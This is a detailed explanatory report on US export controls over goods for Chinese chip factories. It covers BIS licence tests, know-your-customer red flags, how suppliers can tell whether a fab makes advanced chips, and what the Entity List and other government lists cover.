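If the distributor sends all 1,000 parts to one warehouse in Shanghai and can't tell which part will go to which customer, it needs a licence for all of them under BIS's answer. If it can set aside the 600 for the older-chip fab before shipping, it needs a licence for only 400. Better stock records can reduce the number from 1,000 to 250, even if the distributor learns nothing more about the unidentified chipmakers.

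If the parts are EAR99, the unknown-node provision does not apply. The distributor then needs no licence for any of the 1,000, as long as it does not know that any of the unidentified chipmakers has a covered fab.

| Lot | 3B991 parts, separate lots | 3B991 parts, mixed lots | EAR99 parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 for a fab known to make only older chips | No licence | Licence | No licence |
| 150 for a solar-cell maker | No licence | Licence | No licence |
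| 250 for unidentified chipmakers | Licence | Licence | No licence, unless the distributor knows a fab is covered |
| Parts that need a licence | 250 | 1,000 | 0 |

BIS's wording leaves some doubt about whether the 600 parts need a licence, even when they are in a separate lot. Its answer to distributors exempts only items that nobody will use to make chips in China. Read literally, that would exempt the 150 solar parts and leave 850 needing a licence. But the unknown-node provision applies only when the supplier does not know whether a fab makes advanced chips, and BIS told another commenter that the fab control does not apply to 3B991 equipment for use only at an older-chip fab. Requiring a licence for only 250 parts therefore fits the regulation better. BIS was probably thinking of a distributor who could not match units to customers at all.

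The EAR99 case also becomes harder if the distributor learns something about the unidentified chipmakers. Suppose it learns that 50 of the 250 parts bound for them will go to a 14 nm fab. If it can identify those 50, they need a licence and the other 950 in the shipment do not. If the stock is mixed, each part has only a 5 percent chance of reaching the advanced fab, which is not a high probability, but the distributor is certain that some of the shipment will go there. BIS's strict answer on mixed stock was about Category 3 goods, and its answers on the supply chain don't settle whether the knowledge test applies to each part or to the shipment.

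The distributor may also have difficulty getting a licence for the 250 parts that need one. BIS noted that an applicant "would need to know the particulars of the transaction". The distributor needs a licence because it does not know enough about its customers, and for the same reason it may be unable to complete the application. It would probably have to get the buyers' names from the dealer first. If it then found that every buyer made only older chips, it would no longer need the licence.

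### What US persons may do with foreign goods

Section 744.23 applies to anyone who handles an item subject to the EAR, whatever their nationality. It does not cover a Japanese chemical with no American connection, but Section 744.6 (eCFR, *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*) covers some dealings in such goods when a US person takes part. US persons include American citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, companies organised under US law, and anyone in the United States.

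The older part of Section 744.6 prohibits US persons from supporting foreign programmes for weapons of mass destruction without a licence. BIS attached the chip rules to this prohibition through a single is-informed notice to all US persons. In the notice, BIS said that certain dealings with Chinese chip factories "could involve" such support and would therefore need a licence.

The restrictions on goods for fabs follow those in Section 744.23. A US person needs a licence to send goods not subject to the EAR to an advanced fab when they know the fab will use them to develop or make chips. If they don't know the fab's node, they need a licence only for goods that match the descriptions in Category 3, groups B to E. Certain advanced chipmaking machines need a licence for any destination in China, whatever the fab makes.

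Unlike Section 744.23, the fab provisions in Section 744.6 apply only if the fab's owner or ultimate parent is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. A US company therefore does not need a licence under Section 744.6 to supply a Korean company's advanced fab in China with Japanese-made chemicals that are not subject to the EAR. It would need a licence under Section 744.23 to send American chemicals to the same fab.

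Section 744.6 covers people who authorise a shipment, deliver the goods or service them. It generally excludes clerical work, such as preparing invoices or arranging freight after someone else has made the decision. According to BIS, it also excludes legal advice on how to comply with the regulations.

In October 2023 BIS exempted individual Americans who work for companies based in the United States or in certain allied and partner countries, unless a company from China or another embargoed country owns a majority of the employer. BIS wanted to ease the burden on these companies and avoid discouraging them from hiring Americans. An American sales manager at a Japanese chemical company can now approve a delivery of Japanese chemicals to a Chinese advanced fab. If she takes the same job at a Chinese distributor, she needs a licence. The eCFR text gives a similar example of a freelancer who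 works for both kinds of company and is exempt for only some of the work.

The exemption covers individuals, so an American company is still bound when it deals in foreign goods itself. A foreign company with no US persons involved is outside Section 744.6, but BIS can still put pressure on it. When a commenter asked about foreign-made goods for Chinese toolmakers, BIS warned that it could add foreign parties to the Entity List if it considered their activities contrary to US security interests.

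Which of the two sections applies can also change. A foreign direct product rule, such as those that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) added in December 2024, can bring a foreign-made machine under the EAR. Section 744.23 can then apply to the machine, and an exemption for the American employee who approves the sale does not remove the need for a licence.

### How BIS reviews applications

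BIS applies a presumption of denial to goods going to China, Macau or another embargoed country, which means it expects to refuse a licence unless the supplier gives a good reason to approve it. In one of its replies, BIS distinguished this from a "policy of denial", under which the applicant cannot make a case. Under the regulation, reviewers consider the technology level, the customer, the supplier's compliance plans and whether a contract already exists.

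A supplier that applies for a licence because it can't tell what a fab makes faces the same presumption as one that knows the fab is advanced. Its best argument would be evidence that the fab makes only older chips, but if that evidence were strong enough, the supplier would not need a licence at all.

BIS presumes it will approve a licence when the end user is headquartered in the United States or in a country in Country Groups A:5 or A:6, which include allies and partners such as South Korea and Taiwan. The presumption doesn't apply if a company based in China or another embargoed country owns a majority of the end user. A Korean chipmaker's advanced fab in China would normally qualify, but a Seoul-based company that is 60 percent owned by a Chinese company would not. The supplier has to apply for a licence in either case.

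BIS reviews some other applications case by case, without a presumption either way. The most useful ground for suppliers to Chinese-owned fabs is that a foreign product performs the same function and does not need a licence under the section. BIS has recognised that EAR99 goods are often available from several sources, so a seller of standard pump oil may have a good claim to case-by-case review, but a seller of a specialised machine part with no foreign equivalent would not.

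The policy on foreign substitutes has become less generous. A commenter had asked BIS to replace its presumption of denial with a review that considered each item's sensitivity. BIS replied in October 2023 that it would presume approval when an equivalent foreign product was available. The regulation now provides only for case-by-case review, in which a US supplier can still argue that refusing a licence would merely hand the sale to a foreign competitor.

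Another supplier, which sold EAR99 goods, feared that applying for a licence for each order would make it lose its advantage in delivery speed, even if BIS approved every application. BIS answered that firms can apply before they have a purchase order, that licences are generally valid for four years, and that goods can then ship as quickly as before. This helps a supplier with a regular customer whom BIS is likely to approve, but it is little help to a firm that has just received an urgent order from a new customer or that expects a refusal.

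Suppliers can't use any licence exception (a standing permission for certain types of export) to avoid the requirements in paragraph (a)(2) of Section 744.23. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs noted that the December 2024 rule introduced an exception for "restricted fabrication facilities", which allows limited exports to less advanced fabs. That exception doesn't override the paragraph (a)(2) requirements either.

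### Changes in 2026

In January 2026 BIS amended the section's review policy for AI chips such as Nvidia's H200. The Federal Register notice added case-by-case review for certain exports of these chips and renumbered a paragraph, but did not change the tests for supplies to fabs. BIS expected about 100 more licence applications a year because companies are more likely to apply under case-by-case review than under a presumption of denial.

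The November 2026 rule put its data-centre controls in a new Section 744.24. BIS also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation on worldwide exports of AI chips that it had never enforced. That rule appears to have made the last amendment to Section 744.23 before 2026, so rescinding it may have changed some of the section's wording. The licence tests for fabs are probably unchanged, since neither BIS's summary nor Morrison Foerster's list mentions a change to them.

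The new data-centre control uses the same knowledge test and also applies it to later changes in use. According to Morrison Foerster, companies that re-export the chips can't rely on the minimum-content rule when there is knowledge of a prohibited use anywhere in the supply chain. BIS's 2023 warning about that rule was narrower, applying only to later parties handling goods already involved in a violation.

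## How can a supplier find out whether a factory is covered?

A supplier has to find out which building its goods are going to and what chips are made there. Nobody publishes this information in full, so suppliers combine what the customer tells them, what their own staff see and what outsiders have reported. BIS explains how it expects suppliers to do this in its "Know Your Customer" guidance, *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732*.

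The guidance relies on red flags, which are facts suggesting that goods may be going to a forbidden use, user or country. A supplier that sees no red flag can generally rely on what the customer says and has no duty to verify it. If the supplier does see one, it must ask questions and then reconsider everything it knows. If it finds an innocent explanation, it can go ahead. Otherwise it should drop the sale or give BIS the facts, for example in a licence application.

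Without a red flag, a supplier has to investigate only where the EAR contain an "express requirement", and the unknown-node provision works like one. A seller of machine parts therefore has to ask about the fab even when the order looks normal, but a seller of EAR99 pump oil can wait for a red flag.

### The steps of an inquiry

Suppose a trading company in Suzhou orders $200,000 worth of parts for deposition machines from an American firm. The parts are classified as 3B991, and the trading company says they are for "a 28 nm customer".

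The firm needs the fab's name and the address of the building that will use the parts. The owner's name is not enough, because a large chipmaker may have old and new lines in different buildings on one campus. If the trading company won't identify the fab, the firm has to decline the order or apply for a licence.

Once the firm has a name, it can ask the fab what the building makes. It is better to ask for the facts that the American definition of advanced chips depends on, such as the type of transistor in a logic chip or the cell area of a DRAM chip, than to ask whether the chips are advanced, because the fab may not use that definition. The firm should also ask whether the building is connected to another and whether the owner plans to upgrade the line, since BIS counts an intention to make advanced chips as a red flag.

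The fab then puts its answers in a signed end-use statement. The Semiconductor Industry Association had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) how much assurance a supplier needs from a customer, and what kind of declaration would provide it. BIS told commenters in 2023 that an end-use statement helps but is not conclusive, which leaves suppliers to set their own standard. A statement such as "planar 28 nm logic, Building 3, no link to Building 4" is more useful than a promise to obey US law, because an outsider can check parts of it.

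After testing the statement against outside evidence, the firm should record what it asked, what it found, who made the decision and why. The EAR generally require exporters to keep their records for five years. Good records can also protect the firm, since the legal question is what it knew when it shipped the parts. If the fab turns out to have a hidden 14 nm line, the records may be the only proof that the firm looked for one.

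The file has to include what the firm's engineers, sales staff and shipping clerks know, because BIS can attribute an employee's knowledge to the company. A firm may not tell its sales force to discourage customers from talking about how they will use the product, because the rules ban self-blinding. BIS warns that a policy of avoiding unwelcome information does not protect a firm from liability and would usually make the penalty worse.

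The supplier should repeat the check when the fab expands, changes owners or places an unusual order. BIS sets no timetable, but a customer that buys parts every month might need a full review once a year and a quick look at each order in between.

### Red flags for chip factories

BIS's older red flags were general, such as a customer offering cash for a very expensive item that buyers would normally finance. The Semiconductor Industry Association asked for examples suited to the chip rules, and BIS has since added more than a dozen flags, most of them about chips. The flags below are the most useful for identifying a covered fab.

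| What the supplier notices | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Before 7 October 2022, the customer advertised an ability to develop or make advanced-node chips | The fab may still have that ability but no longer mention it |
| The customer denies making advanced chips but orders goods that fabs use mainly for them | The denial may be false |
| A fab with only older lines orders equipment designed for advanced chips | It may be making such chips or planning to |
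| A distributor with no factory orders equipment that the supplier normally customises or installs | The real user is unknown |
| A customer wants service on a machine that someone has altered for a more advanced use | The machine may be in a covered fab |
| A new customer shares senior managers or leading engineers with a company on the Entity List | It may be doing the listed company's work |
| A new customer wants a product designed for a company that is now on the Entity List | It may have taken over that company's operations |
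| The customer's building is physically connected to one that makes advanced chips | BIS treats the two as one facility unless an advisory opinion resolves the matter |

The cut-off date in the first row is the day BIS released the chip rules, which gave fabs a reason to hide their abilities. A supplier can look for archived copies of a customer's website, but this won't help with a company founded after 2022. The flag for unsuitable equipment works for the few machines that only advanced fabs need, but most machines can serve both old and new processes. Shared engineers are easy to spot but may be weak evidence, because experienced engineers often move between chipmakers.

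Another red flag would require suppliers to work out what percentage of a customer belongs to listed companies. BIS suspended it in November 2025 along with a wider rule on affiliates, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027. Suppliers still have to consider signs of hidden ownership during the suspension.

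When BIS added more Chinese companies to the Entity List in December 2024, it told exporters that they must continue to check for red flags. A supplier can't stop its inquiry just because a customer isn't on the list.

### What outside evidence can show

Company filings are usually the easiest evidence to get. A chipmaker's annual report or prospectus may give its capacity, its construction plans and its revenue from each generation of chips. These figures often cover the whole company, so they may prove that the company makes advanced chips without showing where.

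Process names are less helpful. According to ChinaTechNews' *Semiconductor Companies Focus on System Performance as Chinese Tech Sector Adapts* (2026), SMIC uses the names N+1, N+2 and N+3 for the processes that follow its 14 nm process. Xie Zhifeng, a co-founder of SMIC, said that Chinese logic chips now perform at levels equivalent to 7 nm and 5 nm. But performance also depends on a chip's design, and the US rule is based on how the fab makes the chip.

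The memory maker CXMT is another example of how names can mislead. Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala (2024), in *Fab Whack-A-Mole*, a report for the research firm SemiAnalysis, wrote that CXMT had relabelled a 17 or 18.5 nm process as 19 nm, and that BIS's October 2023 formula for half-pitch had moved the same process outside the controls. They treated both as loopholes, but CXMT was responsible only for the new name. A supplier that applied the new formula correctly and resumed sales was following the rule.

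The unknown-node provision favours fabs that disclose having only older lines, but some fabs with only older lines may have reasons to stay silent. American Affairs, a policy journal, reported that it was becoming harder to find out how far Chinese chip companies had progressed, because the subject had become politically sensitive. If so, a fab's silence is weak evidence that it is advanced.

Tool orders can reveal more than the buyer intends, because the toolmaker knows which options the buyer chose, how precise the machine has to be and what materials it will handle. An outsider who sees only order totals learns less. McGuire (2025), a former White House official, told a House subcommittee in *Protecting the Foundation* that China bought 90 immersion lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML in 2024, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022, and concluded that most were almost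 certainly going to China's leading chipmakers. However, fabs use this type of machine for 28 nm chips as well as 7 nm ones, so the total doesn't show which buildings are covered.

Service engineers may see the machine running, the equipment around it and sometimes the recipe it follows. American toolmakers no longer have this access at advanced Chinese fabs. McGuire said that they all stopped on-site and remote maintenance there because of the restrictions on US persons, while staff from allied companies continued to work at SMIC and Huawei sites. American engineers can still visit fabs that their employers believe make only older chips, and they might notice an upgrade there unless the customer keeps them away from the new line.

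A teardown, in which engineers open a finished chip and measure its features, gives direct evidence of what a manufacturer can do. In 2026 SemiAnalysis took apart Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor, which SMIC had made on its N+3 process. James (2026) reports in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A* that the spacing between the finest metal lines was 32.5 nm. By that measure N+3 was ahead of Intel's 18A process, but it was 38 percent behind on transistor density. A single measurement can therefore be misleading about how advanced a process is.

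This result leaves little doubt that SMIC has at least one covered fab, but it doesn't show which building the chip came from, which suppliers need to know. Teardowns also have to wait until the chip goes on sale, and they don't help with a fab whose chips never reach the open market.

Permits connect a project to an address. Chinese law requires an environmental assessment for a new chip factory, and the public version may describe the products, planned output, main equipment and chemicals. A construction permit can confirm who is building and how large the building will be. Both documents describe plans that the owner may later change, and the published copies may omit sensitive details. The list of chemicals is also unlikely to show whether a production line is 28 nm or 14 nm.

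Satellite images can show that a fab has expanded, that it stands beside another fab or that a bridge joins the two, but not what happens inside. Commercial databases, such as the one sold by the industry association SEMI, save time by listing fabs with their locations, capacities and nodes. Their compilers draw partly on company announcements and use estimates to fill gaps. A supplier that finds "28 nm" in both a database and a press release may have only one piece of evidence, because the database entry may come from the press release.

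### Two buildings and a wafer bridge

Patel and colleagues reported in October 2024 that a bridge connected two SMIC fabs, and that an automated overhead track on it could carry wafers between them. One fab was on the Entity List and worked on advanced logic for AI chips, while the other could import many foreign tools because it officially ran only older processes. They argued that the two were effectively one fab, since machines in both could process the same wafer.

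The bridge shows that SMIC could share machines between the buildings, but not that it did. Patel and colleagues gave no record of wafers crossing and instead asked readers whether they believed nothing was shared. Examining the finished chips alone wouldn't settle the question either, because a chip doesn't show which building each machine stood in.

Five weeks later, BIS added its red flag for connected buildings, which makes the question much less important. The connection can be a bridge or a tunnel, for example, and the flag applies even if no wafer has ever moved between the buildings. A supplier can't overcome the flag through its own research without an advisory opinion. This is odd, because BIS describes the document as guidance that does not change the EAR.

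The supplier still has to know that the connection exists. A toolmaker's engineer may have walked under the bridge, and anyone who has read about it can look for it on a satellite image, but a tunnel is much harder to find. The guidance also mentions any "other connection" but does not specify whether this includes a shared gas pipe or chemical store. A supplier that finds either would be wise to ask BIS before shipping.

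### Factories with reported links to Huawei

An unlisted fab across the street from a listed one is harder to judge. Patel and colleagues described a start-up, Pengjin High-Tech, that was building a clean room across the street from PXW, an advanced-logic company on the Entity List. They said Huawei controlled many such unlisted companies, and estimated that its network of fabs would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment in 2024. A year later, McGuire told Congress that unlisted Huawei affiliates often stood across the street from listed fabs.

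Pengjin's stated business was gallium nitride, a material used mainly for power and radio chips. Such a factory would normally fall outside the advanced-node definition, and a link to Huawei does not change what it makes. The connected-building flag doesn't apply merely because a listed fab is nearby. Even so, a supplier that has read these reports should compare Pengjin's orders with its stated business. Orders for gallium nitride wafers and the machines to handle them would fit, but an order for an etching machine designed for 7 nm logic would not.

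Ownership records may not show who controls such a company. An investor can hold shares through another firm, and a listed company can direct a factory's work without owning it. The flags for shared managers and inherited products are useful in these cases. If a new customer orders a part that the supplier once designed for a listed company, the customer may have a link to that company that a share register would not show.

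Name checks did not work for three of these companies. SwaySure, Pengxinxu and SiEn became major customers of foreign toolmakers, according to ARY News' *US lawmakers call for broader ban on chipmaking tool sales to China*. In 2024 the leaders of a congressional committee wrote to the Commerce Department alleging that the three had ties to a secret network aiding Huawei. US officials barred exports to them that December.

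McGuire counted the same three companies among five restricted fabs that were top-thirty customers of every major toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. But the specific bans on them came only in December 2024. Before then, a supplier that checked only their names would have found no ban, although the catch-all control already applied if the supplier knew they made advanced chips.

Some sales to listed companies were also lawful. The House Select Committee on the CCP found in *Selling the Forges of the Future*, its report on the toolmakers' business in China, that BIS put SMIC on the Entity List in 2020 with a permissive licensing policy and then approved equipment exports to it. An outsider who sees American machines in a SMIC fab therefore can't assume that the seller broke the rules.

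If a supplier finds that its customer is a front for a listed company, it has few choices. BIS (2022) advised contract chipmakers in this position to refuse the transaction or submit all the facts in a licence application.

### Machines that move after delivery

Even if a supplier correctly identifies the fab it is selling to, it may lose track of its goods. Patel and colleagues warned that a Chinese company can have machines delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, including a restricted one. They did not estimate how many machines had been moved this way.

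Warning signs often appear before the sale. The delivery address may be a warehouse, the delivery date may be vague, or the customer may decline installation and training that buyers usually want. Refusing installation is especially suspicious for a complex machine, because a fab that has spent millions of dollars on it needs it to work. It is less so for a simple pump that the fab's own technicians can fit.

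Other signs appear after installation. Suppose a toolmaker installed an etching machine at a 28 nm fab in Wuxi, and two years later receives a request to repair a machine in Shanghai with the same serial number. The toolmaker has to find out why it moved and whether the move required a licence. If an outside company has modified the machine for a more advanced process, BIS wants the toolmaker to resolve that red flag before repairing it. Servicing a machine that the customer obtained or moved unlawfully could itself be a violation.

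A chemical supplier doesn't get this second chance, because solvent doesn't need repairs from its manufacturer and the customer may use up a drum within days.

### When an older fab starts advanced work

The hardest sites to judge may be those that made only older chips when the supplier first checked. McGuire named new SMIC fabs in Beijing, Shanghai and Tianjin that SMIC describes as 28 nm sites, and said evidence suggested they were working "well below" that level. The testimony did not present the evidence. Even if McGuire is right, a fab can work below 28 nm without being covered, for example by using a planar 22 nm logic process. A supplier should therefore ask which process the fab actually uses and what type of transistor it makes.

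More evidence has emerged about Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker. In November 2025 McGuire told Congress that its affiliate Huali was developing a 7 nm process. In spring 2026, Harici's *US orders chip equipment makers to halt shipments to China's Hua Hong* cited a Reuters report that 7 nm research had begun in 2025 at a site called Fab 6, with support from Huawei-backed SiCarrier. Huali reportedly aimed to produce several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

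Freifeld of Reuters reported that the Commerce Department ordered several equipment companies in April 2026 to stop certain shipments to two Hua Hong facilities. US officials believed the sites might make China's most advanced chips. BTW Media identified the sites as Fab 6 and Fab 8A, which was still under construction.

A supplier that approved Fab 6 in 2024 might have been right at the time. By the end of 2025, several months before the letters, the testimony in Congress gave it a reason to check again. The answer might still have been unclear, because BIS has not said whether a line that makes only prototypes counts as production. Fab 8A was unfinished, so the supplier would have had to judge it by its owner's plans.

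### Why suppliers disagree about the same fab

A large toolmaker can learn a lot about a Chinese fab. Its sales staff discuss future products with the customer, its engineers may work beside the machines, and it has records of the spare parts the fab uses. It can also afford satellite images, databases and Chinese-speaking researchers. A small chemical company may have only a distributor's purchase order and a warehouse address.

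A small supplier can know more than a large one about how its products are used. A small company that makes a specialised photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, may know exactly which process the coating suits, while a large distributor of standard valves may know almost nothing about its final customers.

Two careful suppliers can reach different conclusions, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 100 fabs claim to make only 28 nm chips, but 20 of them secretly have an advanced line. A toolmaker offers an optional feature, which half of the 20 advanced fabs order but only 5 percent of the 80 older ones do. The toolmaker will receive 10 orders from advanced fabs and 4 from older ones, so the chance that a fab ordering the feature is advanced is 10 out of 14, or about 71 percent.

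All 100 fabs buy the same cleaning solvent, so an order leaves the manufacturer's estimate of the chance that the same fab is advanced at 20 percent. If the solvent is EAR99 and there are no other warning signs, the manufacturer can probably ship it without a licence. The toolmaker needs a licence because its machine is in Category 3B and it can't claim to know that the fab makes only older chips.

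Better information can also favour the seller. Suppose two toolmakers offer similar 3B machines to a fab that makes only planar 28 nm chips. One has had engineers there for years and has good grounds to say it knows this, so it can ship without a licence. The other has never been inside and has only a signed statement, which it considers too weak, so it applies for a licence and may lose the order while it waits. The Semiconductor Industry Association warned that such differences would put exporters on an unequal footing, even when they sell to the same Chinese customer.

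Two firms with the same evidence may also disagree about how much doubt is acceptable. For example, a fab might say that it wants an unusually precise machine to reduce defects in its 28 nm chips. A cautious supplier may reject this explanation, while a competitor accepts it after asking for test data. BIS tells both suppliers in its guidance to resolve the red flag, but doesn't specify how strong the explanation has to be.

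## What do existing government lists cover, and what do they leave out?

The US government does not publish a list of covered fabs, but some covered fabs appear on lists it keeps for other purposes. The Entity List restricts exports to named companies. The military end-user list names companies tied to foreign armed forces, and the validated end-user list names approved foreign sites. A supplier that looks up a customer on all three may still not know what the customer makes in a particular building.

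### How a company gets onto the Entity List

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the Entity List. Its members are the departments of Commerce (the chair), State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. Any member can propose a name. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, the committee must vote within 30 days after the chair circulates the proposal, unless all members agree to wait. It adds a company by majority vote but can remove one or change its entry only by unanimous vote.

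If four departments vote, three can list a company over the objection of the fourth. The company then stays on the list as long as any one department wants it there. A department that loses a vote can take the matter to two higher interagency bodies and finally to the President. A listed company can ask the committee to remove it, but it can't appeal the decision under the EAR.

To list a company, the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that the company has acted against US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can therefore list a company that has not yet made an advanced chip, or list a chip company for reasons that have little to do with fabs. For example, it listed Shanghai Fudan Microelectronics partly for supplying technology to Russian military users (Federal Register, 2025).

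An entry gives the company's name, addresses and any known aliases. It also specifies which goods need a licence and how BIS will review applications. For Chinese chip companies, the licence requirement usually covers everything subject to the EAR. It applies whether the company is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user, and licence exceptions are rarely available.

List entries name companies, while the fab control in Section 744.23 covers buildings. If a listed company has an old fab and an advanced one, suppliers need a licence for both. If an unlisted sister company owns the advanced fab, a supplier that only checks names will find no match.

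BIS can also list an address without naming a company, for example when several listed companies use it or when BIS doesn't know who is there. The licence requirement then applies to everyone at that address. But BIS lists addresses because goods sent there are at high risk of being diverted, so an entry doesn't show whether anyone makes chips there.

### What Footnote 5 adds

Some entries on the Entity List are marked Footnote 5. The committee that decides who is on the list gives this mark to companies it has found to be involved in developing or making advanced-node chips, or at risk of becoming involved. This is the closest the US government comes to publicly identifying advanced chipmakers.

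Footnote 5 brings more foreign-made equipment under US jurisdiction. The December 2024 foreign direct product rules can already apply to a machine because it contains a single chip, and they cover a much longer list of machines for companies with that designation. BIS treats any chip in a machine as a red flag that the seller must resolve.

Suppose a Korean company builds a deposition machine with a control chip from Taiwan and no American parts. If the footnote's rule covers that type of machine, the company needs a US licence to sell it to SwaySure, whose listing carries the footnote. It might not need a licence to sell the same machine to an unlisted fab that makes the same chips as SwaySure, because the machine might then be outside the EAR. A Japanese competitor may be exempt in both cases, because Japan, unlike South Korea, is one of 33 countries that CSIS counted as excluded from some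 US restrictions on chipmaking equipment.

Under Section 744.23, as published by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Entity List's requirements replace both the advanced-fab requirement and the unknown-node provision for goods going to a company with Footnote 5. The supplier therefore needs a licence whatever it knows about the fab's chips, and no longer has to investigate transistors or cell areas.

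Moving these companies to the Entity List also lets BIS treat them differently from one another. No licence exception can override the fab control, but BIS can allow one for a particular listed company. Wuhan Xinxin (XMC), a subsidiary of the memory maker YMTC, has a Footnote 5 designation, but BIS lets suppliers use the exception for restricted fabrication facilities to send it certain less advanced chipmaking equipment.

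As a result, a supplier of ordinary 3B991 parts may be able to ship them to XMC without a licence, even though the committee found a significant risk that XMC would become involved in advanced chips. The same supplier needs a licence to ship those parts to an unlisted fab if it can't find out what the fab makes. CSIS criticised the exception for a different reason, warning that it could help China produce its own high-bandwidth memory.

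### The December 2024 listings

Companies had asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in their comments to identify the factories that make advanced chips. BIS replied in December 2024 that it supported identifying them, and presented new listings as its response. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (BIS, 2024) added 140 parties, 136 of them in China, two in South Korea, one in Japan and one in Singapore.

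Few of the listed entities were fabs. BIS did not count them by type, but their names and its stated reasons for listing them allow a rough count.

| Type of party | Number added | With Footnote 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip manufacturers | 4 | 4 |
| Research centres and laboratories | 5 | 5 |
| Investors and companies that buy foreign chip firms | 3 | 0 |
| Toolmakers, their suppliers and others | 128 | 0 |
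| Total | 140 | 9 |

The four manufacturers were SwaySure, Pengxinxu, SiEn and XMC. The research group included a SMIC development company in Shanghai, which may well have its own production lines. Most of the 128 were toolmakers and their subsidiaries, but some made gases, wafers or chip design software. The 140 entries covered far fewer separate businesses. For example, nine were companies with the toolmaker Naura's name.

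BIS also added Footnote 5 to seven existing entries: SMIC, three of its manufacturing subsidiaries, the chipmakers PXW and Fujian Jinhua, and a Shanghai research centre. In total, 16 parties received the footnote, and about ten of them were chip manufacturers.

Seven other SMIC entries, including its companies in Shenzhen and Tianjin, received a stricter review policy but no Footnote 5 designation. A supplier to one of these companies therefore has to consider both the Entity List and the fab control.

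A listing does not always mean that BIS will refuse a licence. BIS presumes that it will deny all applications for SiEn, but it reviews less sensitive goods for SwaySure and Pengxinxu case by case. It also reviews applications to supply SMIC case by case when the goods are for making 200 mm wafers, an older and smaller size, at a plant that uses that size. This policy makes sense only if some SMIC fabs worry BIS less than others, so the company's listing is not proof that every SMIC building is a covered fab.

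The best-known omission was CXMT, which CSIS described as China's strongest producer of DRAM. CXMT expanded its capacity from 70,000 wafers a month in 2022 to 200,000 in 2024, according to a press report that CSIS cited. CSIS concluded that CXMT was left off because its orders were too valuable for the equipment industry to give up. It also mentioned an unconfirmed report that the Japanese government had argued against a listing. Both explanations are plausible, but officials have confirmed neither.

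The 140 also did not include Hua Hong or Pengjin, the start-up across the street from PXW. YMTC was missing because the United States had already listed it in December 2022.

According to CSIS, the catch-all control should already have covered most of the activities that worried BIS, but a listing removes doubt and helps allied governments, which have fewer staff to work out what a Chinese company does. BIS expected the listings to bring in 200 more licence applications a year, eight times its October 2022 estimate for the provisions on fabs and toolmaking. The two figures cover different sets of customers, but they suggest that BIS expected listing companies by name to affect more trade than controlling them by description.

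### More than a year without additions

BIS promised in December 2024 to list more companies as it identified them. In September 2025 it added some Chinese chip companies, including Shanghai Fudan and Sino IC Technology. But it gave these two Footnote 4, a different mark that it uses for companies involved in high-performance computing, so a supplier can't assume that every chip company on the list has an advanced fab.

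*Trump's Commerce chief Lutnick criticized over chip exports after Nvidia CEO resignation* (Shepardson, 2026) reported on 12 November that the United States had made no further additions since October 2025, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters had reported in June that the administration was holding off on listing more than 100 companies that officials had flagged as security risks, including CXMT and the AI company DeepSeek. It is unclear how many of the others own fabs.

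The committee's procedure allows such a delay because it sets a 30-day limit for voting on a proposal but no deadline for publishing a name after the vote. Officials can also avoid the 30-day limit by not making a proposal. On the same day as Shepardson's report, Senator Tom Cotton urged the Commerce Department to deny CXMT access to American technology.

Two US lists now differ on CXMT. According to DIGITIMES's *YMTC, CXMT relisting shows US-China tech controls are moving beyond chips* (2026), the memory makers YMTC and CXMT returned to the Defense Department's list of Chinese Military Companies in June 2026. An entry on that list does not by itself create a licence requirement under the EAR. A supplier that finds CXMT there has a reason to ask about military use, but still has to work out whether CXMT's fabs make advanced chips.

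BIS can also restrict a fab without listing anyone. Under its procedure, the committee can choose an is-informed notice to particular firms instead of a public entry. A supplier that did not receive one of the April 2026 letters about Hua Hong would have found nothing about the two sites on the Entity List.

### The military end-user list

The military end-user list names companies that the US government has found to be military end users in countries such as China. Military end users include armed forces, national police and intelligence agencies, as well as companies whose work supports military uses. The End-User Review Committee also maintains this list, under the same voting rules.

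If a Chinese company is on the list, a sale to it counts as a sale to a military end user, and the supplier can't argue that it thought the company was civilian. But the supplier needs a licence only for the goods specified in the military rule, so an entry restricts much less than a typical Entity List entry does.

BIS's list of military end users is expressly incomplete. A supplier that knows an unlisted company is a military end user still needs a licence. BIS has therefore already combined a catch-all control with a list of examples, which is relevant to whether it should publish a list of covered fabs.

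The military list is little help in identifying fabs covered by the control. A company that makes 40 nm chips for missiles can be a military end user without having a covered fab, and the list can leave out a company whose covered fab makes 7 nm chips for phones.

### Approved sites and the Korean fabs

The validated end-user list, part of a programme BIS created in 2007, names foreign companies that the US government trusts. Suppliers can send approved goods to a validated site under a general authorisation instead of an individual licence. The list gives each company's approved sites and the goods that each may receive, which makes it the most precise of the three lists. It shows that BIS can publish rules for individual Chinese factories.

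Here too, a single department can block a loosening of controls but not a tightening. According to BIS's *Supplement No. 9 to Part 748*, the committee must be unanimous to approve a company or add goods to its authorisation, but it can remove a company by majority vote.

In December 2024 the committee removed three Chinese companies from the programme: the chipmakers CSMC and HHGrace, which is part of Hua Hong, and the toolmaker AMEC, which had asked to leave. BIS did not add HHGrace to the Entity List in the same rule, so the company lost its special approval and was left with no special status. A supplier could not tell from this whether HHGrace's fabs were advanced.

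The most important validated sites belonged to two South Korean companies. Samsung makes NAND in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM in Wuxi and NAND in Dalian. While these fabs were validated, suppliers could send them approved machines and parts without getting a BIS license for each shipment.

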